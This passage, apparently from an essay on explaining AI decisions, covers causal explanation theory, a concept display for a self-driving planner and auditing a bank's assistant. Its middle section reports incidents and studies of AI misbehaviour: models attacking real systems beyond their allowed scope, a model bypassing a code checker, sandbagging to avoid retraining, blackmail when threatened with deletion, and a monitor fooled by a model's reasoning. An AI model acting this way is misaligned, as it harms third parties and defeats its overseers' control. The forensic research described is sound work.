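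Halpern and Pearl also show that giving unknown causes a name can turn them into an explanation. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube would cause this, and that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons she cannot identify. As long as those reasons stay in the background of the causal model, she may have no explanation for the blank screen. But if someone names them and adds the name to the model as a variable, it qualifies as a cause and therefore as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to invoking gods, and to giving a cluster of symptoms a medical name. "We declined you because your risk indicator was high" could easily be an explanation of this kind. If the indicator is only a name for whatever makes the system decline people, the applicant has learned nothing she can use, though she may well think she has.

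### The car that stopped at a traffic cone

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test drive in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. A display in the car showed that its planner, the network that decides where to drive, was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

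Tomov works for the self-driving company Motional, which ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Eoin Kenny and colleagues published it in *Nature* in September 2026. Their method, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), inserts a component into the planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained this component on 130 million driving scenes labelled with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The component turns the planner's internal state into these concepts and makes the planner's last stage use them to choose a path. The display shows people the same concepts.

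In this design, the displayed concepts take part in the decision, whereas an explanation that a system writes afterwards does not. The concepts can still be wrong about the road, as the imaginary vehicle was. They also explain the planner with CW-Net installed, and may not explain the original. Kenny and colleagues trained the modified planner to imitate the original's driving, and Tomov reports that its performance differs by less than 1% from that of leading planners, but two planners could drive alike for different reasons.

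The cone example shows a gap in Halpern and Pearl's definition, because EX4 requires that the asker already consider the explanation possible. The operator presumably never imagined that the planner was reacting to a vehicle that was not there, so the true cause lay outside $K$, and an explanation that only narrowed down $K$ could not have identified it. The display had to introduce this possibility before he could test it. Removing the cone then disproved his old theory.

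In another episode, the car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up zone. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". In this case, the driver could tell from the explanation what to do, and he changed the car's position relative to the parked cars. The value fell and the car drove on.

The most serious case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely each time it approached him, so the safety driver assumed the planner had noticed him, but the display showed almost no response to a cyclist. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's sensors had detected him, but nobody had set up this experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. It was choosing paths that would have hit him, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the car. The driver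 became more careful before anyone had worked out why this was happening.

The observer's question was why the car stopped rather than drove on. It stopped because the emergency brake overrode the planner, which the concept display did not show. The display did give a reason to doubt the driver's own answer, but even that reason was uncertain at the time because CW-Net was worse at recognising bicycles than other things, according to Centrum.cz. A low value could have meant either that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the display was missing him, and only the later analysis settled which.

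### Did the explanations help other people?

The researchers also ran online studies with recordings of the car, because a few episodes on test drives cannot show that explanations help people in general. One study had nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another had 99 participants, not counting those excluded for failing attention checks. Some of them saw the concepts, and others saw the car's speed and steering. The Rundown reports that the concepts improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events. According to Centrum.cz, the concepts helped most where the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition.

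We would expect that pattern if an explanation has to add to what people know. Someone who already believes the car is stopping for a stopped vehicle gains little from a display that confirms it. Another, simpler reason is that people whose first guess is right have less room to improve.

These results concern prediction, and nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes. The Rundown notes that the researchers tested only one type of planner in a limited number of situations. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, which they might not have in traffic. The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Motional and that the technology is the subject of a patent application.

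### Experts and everyone else

Nine experts are too few to show whether experts and lay people need different explanations of a car. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of audience more directly by having people with and without a background in AI judge robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot gave only bare numbers from its decision process. Both groups trusted these numbers too much, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI tended to think the numbers would help diagnose faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. The others tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

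Whether experts can spot what is wrong with a bad explanation depends on what they are expert in. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
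|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, they often highlighted regions with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Adding explanations to the biased model made a difference of about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. These clinicians knew a great deal about lungs, but most did not know that AI models could be biased in this way. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, the images gave a fact to people who lacked the rule for interpreting it.

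A confident mistake can also do more harm to a reader who would have done well without help, as was true for the strong predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' training experiments.

### When explanations increase misplaced trust

The cyclist case is encouraging because the explanation made the driver trust the planner less, and he was right to. Explanations often increase trust instead. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. As a result, people who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who received only the advice.

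Clearer explanations do not always help people catch a model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's full formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw the model's formula were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment.

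That result is a problem for judging explanations only by whether they help people predict the system's output, as we have so far. People can learn to predict a model well and still fail to notice when it is wrong. An engineer debugging the bank's system mainly needs to predict its output, but the applicant needs to know whether the refusal was a mistake. To find out, she has to compare the reason with something outside the system, such as the bank's published rules or her own records.

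So the bank should test whether customers understand its letters, rather than ask them whether the letters are clear. It could give some customers a letter and ask what the system would do with a form that had an income figure but no phone number, or with a completed form from somebody who had a default. It could also include letters about refusals that broke the bank's own rules and count how many readers notice. A letter that helps readers make more correct predictions but notice fewer errors may be good enough for the engineer, who has other ways to catch a mistake, but the applicant usually has only the letter.

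## What can a developer with complete logs establish?

Developers are usually best placed to investigate an output, because they can keep complete records, restart a run from any recorded point and swap parts of the system. Anthropic did all of this for its September 2026 assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. In each incident, a model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to find a secret on a simulated network. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

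### The foil and the records

The investigator first has to choose the foil, because it determines what to count. Anthropic mostly wanted to know why a model kept attacking rather than standing down, so it sorted replays by whether the attack continued. For the bank's applicant, the foil is still "referred to an officer".

The developer also needs the exact versions and inputs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, lists the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for agents. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, which will have changed since. The essay suggests having a language model simulate the services' replies. Anthropic did this for its longer replays and warns that the models may have behaved differently as a result. The bank's task is easier if it saved the result of the applicant's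 credit lookup, because it can feed that result back in instead of making a new lookup.

A developer with complete logs also has to find the right records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of the missed runs turned out to be the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

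### Was the recorded output typical?

A developer can measure how often a model behaves a certain way by replaying the same run many times without changing it. In one of the incidents, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, recognised the company's name as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from that moment and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Anyone reading only the original transcript would wrongly conclude that the model stops once it realises its target is real.

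The name did matter. When Anthropic replaced it with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. So the real name helps to explain why the model stopped rather than continued, although continuing was far more likely either way. (Sober's rule, which requires the cause to make the fact likelier than the foil, would exclude this answer.)

It is harder to say what would have happened later. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of a stop within 200 actions would be about 68% (1 − 0.945²⁰). If the same runs tend to continue each time, many might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

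Behaviour rates also help to separate the model's influence from that of its situation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, October 2026) describes a further incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The difference is large, but Anthropic cautions about similar comparisons in its own assessment, because a model that continues another model's transcript may not behave as it would from the start.

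### Swapping two things at once

The bank can now change the income field and the policy document separately, then together, and record the score difference between "declined" and "referred to an officer" each time. In this version, unlike the simpler one that approved every complete form, filling in the income also makes a referral more likely than a refusal.

| Income field | Policy document | Score difference | Probability of "declined" |
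|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | New | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Filled in | New | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Blank | Old | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Filled in | Old | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Filling in the income lowers the score difference by 2.0, and restoring the old document lowers it by 1.5. Making both changes lowers it by 2.5, which is less than the 3.5 obtained by adding their separate effects.

This makes it impossible to say what share of the refusal is due to the policy. If the bank swaps the document first, the document accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5, or 60%. If it fills in the income first, swapping the document afterwards accounts for only the change from −1.0 to −1.5, or 20%. A bank that wanted to blame the customer could choose the second order and report, with correct arithmetic, that her blank income field was 80% responsible.

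Averaging the policy's shares under the two orders would give it 40%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain fairly. But fairness between contributors is a convention, and the run contains no such division. The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. In percentage points of probability, the document's share is 64% or 16%, depending on the order.

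The bank can instead report the document's effect in each situation. The new document multiplies the odds of a refusal rather than a referral by about 4.5 when the income field is blank and by about 1.6 when it is filled in. The difference would make sense if the document's main instruction concerns incomplete forms.

This kind of overlap can hide a cause completely, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists it among the common ways swaps go wrong. A swap can also remove only part of the factor under study, or accidentally change something else, such as the length of the input.

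### What would have stopped the attack?

Anthropic used swaps to get a clear answer about why Claude Opus 4.7 continued attacking a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model might not have realised that the company was real, or it might have assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic added different evidence to the transcript and measured how often the model still interacted with the company's system.

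| Added to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, which fits the model's earlier reasoning that the website was real. Evidence about permission made a large difference. But a prohibition can stop a model regardless of what it had assumed, so these replays are better evidence of what would have prevented the attack than of what the model believed.

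Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library after writing repeatedly that the internet it had reached was a simulation. If that belief had caused it to publish the software, evidence against the belief should have changed its behaviour. Stronger signs of a real network, introduced just before the model settled on its plan, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same share as before.

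Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line saying explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to do the same thing. It would be risky to assume that the model always changes course when told a target is real. According to Kumari, the UK AI Security Institute found that in the later incident Mythos 5 continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

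### Restarting from the middle

The Mythos 5 transcript contains almost 1,900 actions, too many to edit one by one. An investigator can narrow the search by restarting the run from different points. If restarts from action 500 almost always end in the behaviour and restarts from action 250 rarely do, something between those points made it likely. The investigator can then halve that interval and repeat the test. An investigator can also use this method within a single chain of thought, restarting after each sentence.

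Anthropic also inserted sentences into the reasoning before restarting. When the insertion came at the point where the research model had originally stopped, the model stopped in every replay after a claim that the situation was real and continued in every replay after a claim that it was a simulation. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral sentence, compared with 5.5% with no insertion. That difference may be partly chance, but the neutral sentence is still the right baseline, for the same reason that Rastogi tested irrelevant sentences.

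In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it is already on it, which is a kind of momentum.

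Momentum might also explain how the model interpreted the evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the outputs were real, whereas the original model was not asked. However, the original model still addressed the question for most of the outputs, and it described 72% of them as simulated.

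Each restart keeps everything that came before it, including the model's earlier misconduct, so a restart at action 1,400 cannot explain why the model had taken that course by then.

### Mistake or misalignment?

An investigator may find which changes stop a behaviour and still not know why the system behaved that way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. The distinction affects what the developer should do, because a filter that blocks dangerous commands may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that intends the harm may find a way round it.

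The essay calls this kind of investigation "model forensics". The research paper *Model Incrimination* (2026) attempts it in six simulated environments where AI agents do something worrying. The investigators first read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then tested them by changing the prompt or the environment. Their standard of evidence was agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

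In one case, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic code checker to a software library. The library already contained many errors, and the checker blocked the model's change until somebody fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the checker, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested the hypothesis that it was avoiding effort.

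If that hypothesis is right, the model should use fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors to fix, and the investigators found that workarounds declined smoothly as the number of errors fell. They also tested whether the model had misunderstood the task by asking it about the same situation in the third person. If it had thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, some of its answers should have said so, but none did. The investigators concluded that the model has a real tendency to take the easier course.

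The investigators had more trouble finding out whether the model knew that the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide its workaround, so they let the model choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. It was no more likely to choose the narrow review after a workaround than after doing the job properly. But it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to use a workaround but not to hide it. The investigators therefore have little confidence in their finding that the model was not misaligned.

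*Model Incrimination* also reports that frontier models strategically exploit flaws in grading, while weaker models do not. Overall, it concludes that simple methods work well, namely reading the model's reasoning and editing its environment.

The essay lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers found benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion and blackmailed the people responsible. This happened in 86% of runs, and in 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. The cases were chosen to show that benign explanations are common, so they can't be used to estimate how common. Some of the explanations are also not very benign. For example, the essay attributes the overly aggressive actions of Claude Mythos Preview to an excessive drive to complete the user's task. Anthropic's assessment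 later described similar persistence in Mythos 5 as recklessness, counted it as a form of misalignment, and cited Mythos Preview as an earlier example.

Reading the chain of thought first can also mislead an investigator. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it concluded from the model's talk of a simulation that nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

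The activations also did not establish what the model believed. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a natural-language autoencoder produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real. The tool's output also sometimes described the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, but Anthropic points out that a model arguing that it is in a simulation would probably be described that way anyway. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

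### The disagreement over o3

An argument about OpenAI's model o3 shows how much an investigator can learn by editing a model's environment. Before taking an arithmetic test, o3 read documentation warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. It sometimes scored badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have been trying to avoid those consequences, or it might have taken the warning as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

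Investigators found that DeepSeek-R1 often read the warning as an instruction. When they removed the confusing features of the task, without telling the model to do its best, R1 stopped sandbagging. The same edits also stopped o3 from sandbagging, so the investigators concluded that confusion explained the behaviour of both models.

A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected that confusion should not depend on what the warning threatens. When the documentation threatened consequences unrelated to the model's deployment or abilities, o3 did not sandbag. The investigators answered that the prompt opened by saying the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat about deployment contradicted it. The critic then shared results from prompts without that opening, each run 200 times. Under many of them, o3 still sandbagged to avoid being retrained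 or withheld, and it did not sandbag under the unrelated threats. The investigators accepted that this answered their point.

The critic also objected, more generally, that some combination of edits can probably make any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The investigators replied that they had aimed their edits only at confusion, developed them on R1, and applied them to o3 without further adjustment. This rules out a search for whatever edits happened to work, but it leaves open a second cause. If o3 sandbags only when it is unsure what the user wants and also has something to lose, then removing the uncertainty, as the investigators did, would stop the sandbagging even though the other condition was also a cause.

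The investigators conceded that they had been wrong to say confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and the critic ended up claiming only that avoiding the consequences explained some of it. An experiment like the bank's two-by-two swap that tested each threat with both clear and confusing versions of the task would address the disagreement more directly than further edits to only the clarity or only the threat.

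### Tracing the behaviour to training

Logs of a run cannot show why the model already had certain tendencies when the run began. To find out, the developer needs training records and, ideally, the means to repeat part of the training.

Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 was so prone to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It looked first at reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Late in this stage, a classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 2.0% of training episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.5% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better in later tests, so these rates cannot explain the difference between the two models.

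On certain computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 justified risky or dishonest acts by saying that the websites were simulated, which was true in training. This more specific excuse looked promising as an explanation. Mythos 5 used it in about 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both behaved much better than Mythos 5, but only Mythos 5.1 used the excuse less often late in training (0.022%, compared with 0.21% for Opus 5). Anthropic concluded that it had not found a definitive root cause.

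Anthropic had more success with a training experiment. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for instance by admitting that a task is impossible. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained with the extra tasks about 2.8.

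This experiment in effect swaps one component of training and replays the rest. It matters because Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early tasks of this kind and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The experiment supports that view only indirectly, because its extra tasks were more varied than those Anthropic had removed. It also shows what reduces biased reasoning, which may be unrelated to what caused it.

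Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then placing it in a simplified simulation of the attack OpenAI's agents had carried out on the company Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models attacked. Rewarding cheating can evidently produce such behaviour, but the experiment does not establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

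For smaller models, developers can sometimes trace a behaviour to particular training examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an open model with about 7 billion parameters that began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. The change appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour. Retraining was needed to show that the examples contributed to the behaviour, because the probes alone could show only that they resembled it. It is also the most expensive step for a large model.

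### Developers' accounts of their own systems

Most of what the public knows about such causes comes from the developers. In 2025, three developers reported very different kinds of cause. OpenAI explained why an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, xAI explained why its chatbot Grok had written a series of extremist posts in July, and Anthropic explained why Claude's answers had got worse over several weeks.

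| Account | Cause named | Evidence given | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Several training changes in combination, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A description of the changes and of the tests before release | Whether the model would have flattered users without any one of the changes |
| xAI on Grok | Lines in the instructions that told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the post it was answering | The lines themselves, which xAI said it had identified by experiment | The experiments, and the full input behind each post |
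| Anthropic on Claude | Three faults in serving: requests sent to the wrong servers, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug | A timeline, technical details and estimates of how many requests were affected | Which requests each fault affected |

OpenAI was right to be tentative in its account. Changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together, and testing that would mean retraining the model with different combinations of them. xAI stressed that the cause was separate from the underlying language model, but instructions affect output only through a model. If another model had replied harmlessly to the same instructions and posts, Grok's model would also have been part of the explanation.

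A developer's explanation can change as it investigates further, as happened with the 2026 incidents. On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it had decided that the evidence pointed to biased reasoning and recklessness. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

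The first account was also more comfortable for Anthropic, since a configuration error reflects less badly on a model than misalignment does. Nothing in the assessment suggests that Anthropic chose it for that reason, but Anthropic settled on the milder reading even though the complete transcripts already existed in July. The later account deserves more trust partly because it includes admissions against the company's interest, such as the mistake in training Mythos 5.

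Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check whether the model had enough information to identify where it was. But outsiders cannot rerun the experiments on the internal research model, inspect the training episodes or search the 481 million transcripts for a fifth incident. They also cannot verify Anthropic's claim that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

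Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees. How much the public learns from such work depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a separate review of part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

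## What can an outside auditor establish without complete logs?

A consumer group hears from several people whose incomplete applications the bank's assistant declined. The group has no logs, but it can submit the same online form as any customer. It could try to show that leaving the income field blank makes a refusal more likely. It could also try to show that the blank field is why the assistant declined one woman's application last month rather than referring it to an officer.

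With enough queries, an outside auditor can test how a system generally responds to an edit in its input. Queries usually cannot establish why the system produced one past output for a particular person's form, because the auditor does not know which version of the model handled the form, what hidden instructions and documents it received, or how the random draw came out.

### How many queries a general claim needs

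To test the general claim, the group sends some forms with an income figure and some without, and compares how often the assistant declines each kind. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs it needs of each kind is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the edit made no difference, an auditor would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

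| Refusal rates to tell apart | Runs needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 73% and 38% | 28 |
| 73% and 63% | 338 |
| 73% and 68% | 1,302 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A group that stopped at 30 runs of each kind would probably notice the difference between 73% and 38%, but it would miss the difference between 73% and 63% about 87% of the time. If it found no effect, that would be weak evidence that there was none.

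Testing many edits takes even more runs. If the group tries 20 edits that do nothing, on average one will appear to matter at the 5% significance threshold. A simple correction divides that threshold by 20. Distinguishing 73% from 63% then takes about 640 runs of each kind instead of about 340.

The group should alternate between the two kinds of form. If it sent all the blank forms first and the bank replaced the model halfway through, it might mistake the effect of the new model for the effect of the income figure. It should also vary the other details on the forms, since 338 runs of a single form show only how the assistant treats that form.

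### From a rate to one refusal

Suppose the assistant retrieves the new policy document for a random half of all forms and the old one for the rest. It would then decline 55.5% of blank forms and 22.5% of completed ones, based on the refusal rates from the bank's two-by-two experiment. The group can measure both figures accurately without ever learning that there are two documents. Each run returns only one reply, so the group can't distinguish a 73% refusal rate for blank forms under one document and 38% under the other from a constant rate of 55.5%.

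The group can use the two rates to bound the share of past refusals that an income figure would have prevented. Of every 1,000 blank forms, the assistant declines 555. If the same forms had included an income figure, it would have declined 225. So a figure would have prevented at least 330 of the 555 refusals, or 59%. The true share could be as high as 100%, depending on how the random draws in the two cases are correlated.

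That result is useful for a group of customers, but for the woman who was declined last month it gives a probability at best, and only if the system has not changed since and her form resembled the test forms. The bank can establish more about her case if it saved her log and the random seed.

An outsider could settle a single case by queries alone if the rates were extreme, which they seldom are for deployed language models. If the assistant declined every form with the field blank and no completed ones, over a period that included her application, the group could safely conclude that it declined hers because of the blank field.

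### The bouncer problem

The group could instead ask the bank for its explanation. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare this to asking a nightclub's bouncer why he turned somebody away. A bouncer who discriminates by skin colour won't admit it, because that is illegal, so he will give a reason the person is likely to accept, such as the wrong shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that nobody can catch such a lie from one explanation. They assume a fairly strict standard, under which the stated reason must be true of the person and fit the decision she received. She can check both of these, but she can't check whether everyone with the same shoes gets the same treatment, which must be the case for the explanation to be honest.

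A dishonest provider can meet this standard as follows:

1. It makes the decision using a forbidden feature, such as age.
2. It constructs a second rule that ignores the forbidden feature but gives the same decision for this one person.
3. It explains the second rule.

The second step is easy because, for any person and any yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules that ignore the forbidden feature agree with the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan show how to build such a rule from a decision tree by removing every question about age and keeping the branch that the person would have followed. In their example, the club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and blames the disguise, although it would have admitted a 49-year-old in the same disguise.

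Le Merrer and Trédan call those two guests an incoherent pair. The guests match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions, so the permitted features cannot account for the difference. If a provider relies on a forbidden feature, at least one such pair always exists. An auditor who looks for one is applying Mill's method of difference.

An auditor can take a long time to find a pair of customers who differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to assess credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers, treating employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features. They then replaced customers' forbidden features with those of other real customers. Replacing all four at once changed the decision 4.25% of the time, and replacing only sex and marital status changed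 it 0.27% of the time.

If each test pair has a chance $p$ of being incoherent, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. By this formula, an auditor needs about 110 to 1,700 pairs, depending on the feature, to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 to 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9%. Either way, a provider could block anyone who sent that many queries.

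These were ordinary networks that no one had built to discriminate. Incoherent pairs were rare because the forbidden features seldom changed the decision, so a lender that relied heavily on age would be easier to catch. The bank's assistant would be harder to catch because it samples its replies, so one incoherent pair proves nothing. The group would have to compare refusal rates, which would again take 338 runs of each kind.

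### Misleading without lying

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting and want the most informative explanation they can get. The setting is adversarial when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may contest it. The bank would prefer an explanation she cannot use against it, and it may not need to invent a rule to give her one.

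They argue that the bank can usually find a counterfactual explanation that doesn't involve age, because it has so many to choose from, all of them true. On the German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each customer.

A company can also change an explanation by choosing a different explanation method. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods of scoring each feature's influence to the same person, model and data, and the scores differed markedly. Choosing a different model can change the explanation too. Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, but the explanations differed even for a patient on whom the models agreed. A bank with several equally accurate models could therefore pick the one whose explanations suit it.

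The bank can also choose whom to compare the applicant with. One popular method, SHAP, measures each feature's influence by comparing the applicant with a reference group. In a simple simulation by Bordt and colleagues, changing the reference group from the person's own demographic group to the whole population moved nearly all the influence from one feature to the other. For a female applicant, the first comparison would explain why her result differed from other women's, and the second why it differed from those of customers in general. A bank that reports only the scores doesn't disclose which comparison it chose.

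A provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Many explanation methods test a model on artificial variations of a case, some of them quite unlike any real customer. Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider can change how the model treats these inputs without affecting its decisions about real people. Dylan Slack and colleagues have shown that this is enough to make a biased model look unbiased under widely used explanation methods.

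Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can say which explanation is correct. This seems right about dividing credit between features, but less convincing about a fully specified contrastive question. For example, the assistant either would or would not have referred this applicant if only her income field had been different, or at least there is a true probability that it would have. The provider's freedom comes mainly from choosing the question, so an auditor should choose the foil and the permitted edits before seeing any explanation.

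### What would make a false explanation riskier

Several measures can give an auditor more to rely on than the provider's word. The simplest is to check the provider's explanations against its decisions. Suppose the bank tells one customer that it declined her because her income field was blank. If the consumer group then finds that many customers with blank income fields got referrals, the explanation was at least incomplete. Customers can do some of this checking by pooling their letters, without sending any test forms.

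Bordt and colleagues accept that such checks can expose an explanation with no connection to the model. But they add that anyone who can run these checks can query the system, and may as well ignore the explanations and test it directly for discrimination. That is good advice for an auditor who suspects something specific, but one who doesn't know where to look could still use the bank's explanation as a hypothesis, just as the bank can use its assistant's explanation.

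Repeated audits also discourage a provider from giving misleading explanations, provided that the auditor can test them. A provider that has to answer the same auditor every year risks more damage to its reputation by misleading them than one that explains itself only once.

Committing to a version also helps address the worry that the bank might quietly change the system after a complaint. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a second file that produces the same string. The bank could publish the hash of its model, instructions and policy documents on the day it starts using them. An auditor who is later shown those files can recompute the hash and confirm that they are the ones the bank committed to.

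The hash does not prove that those files produced the applicant's letter, because the bank might have been running something else. To address this, the bank could send each customer a receipt with her letter, containing a hash of the input, versions, retrieved document, seed and reply from her run. This would commit the bank to its record before it knew who would complain. A bank prepared to falsify every record could still cheat, and one that rents its model cannot hash weights it cannot access. But with an honest receipt, an auditor could replay her case. Le Merrer and Trédan call for research on protocols of this general kind, including cryptographic ones, that would make explanations provable.

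### Are queries enough?

Auditing by queries alone has practical advantages. An auditor who submits forms through the bank's website tests the whole deployed system, including filters that an inspection of the model would miss. She chooses what to submit and doesn't depend on the bank to hand over documents. Organisations have long tested for discrimination this way, by sending in people who differ in one respect.

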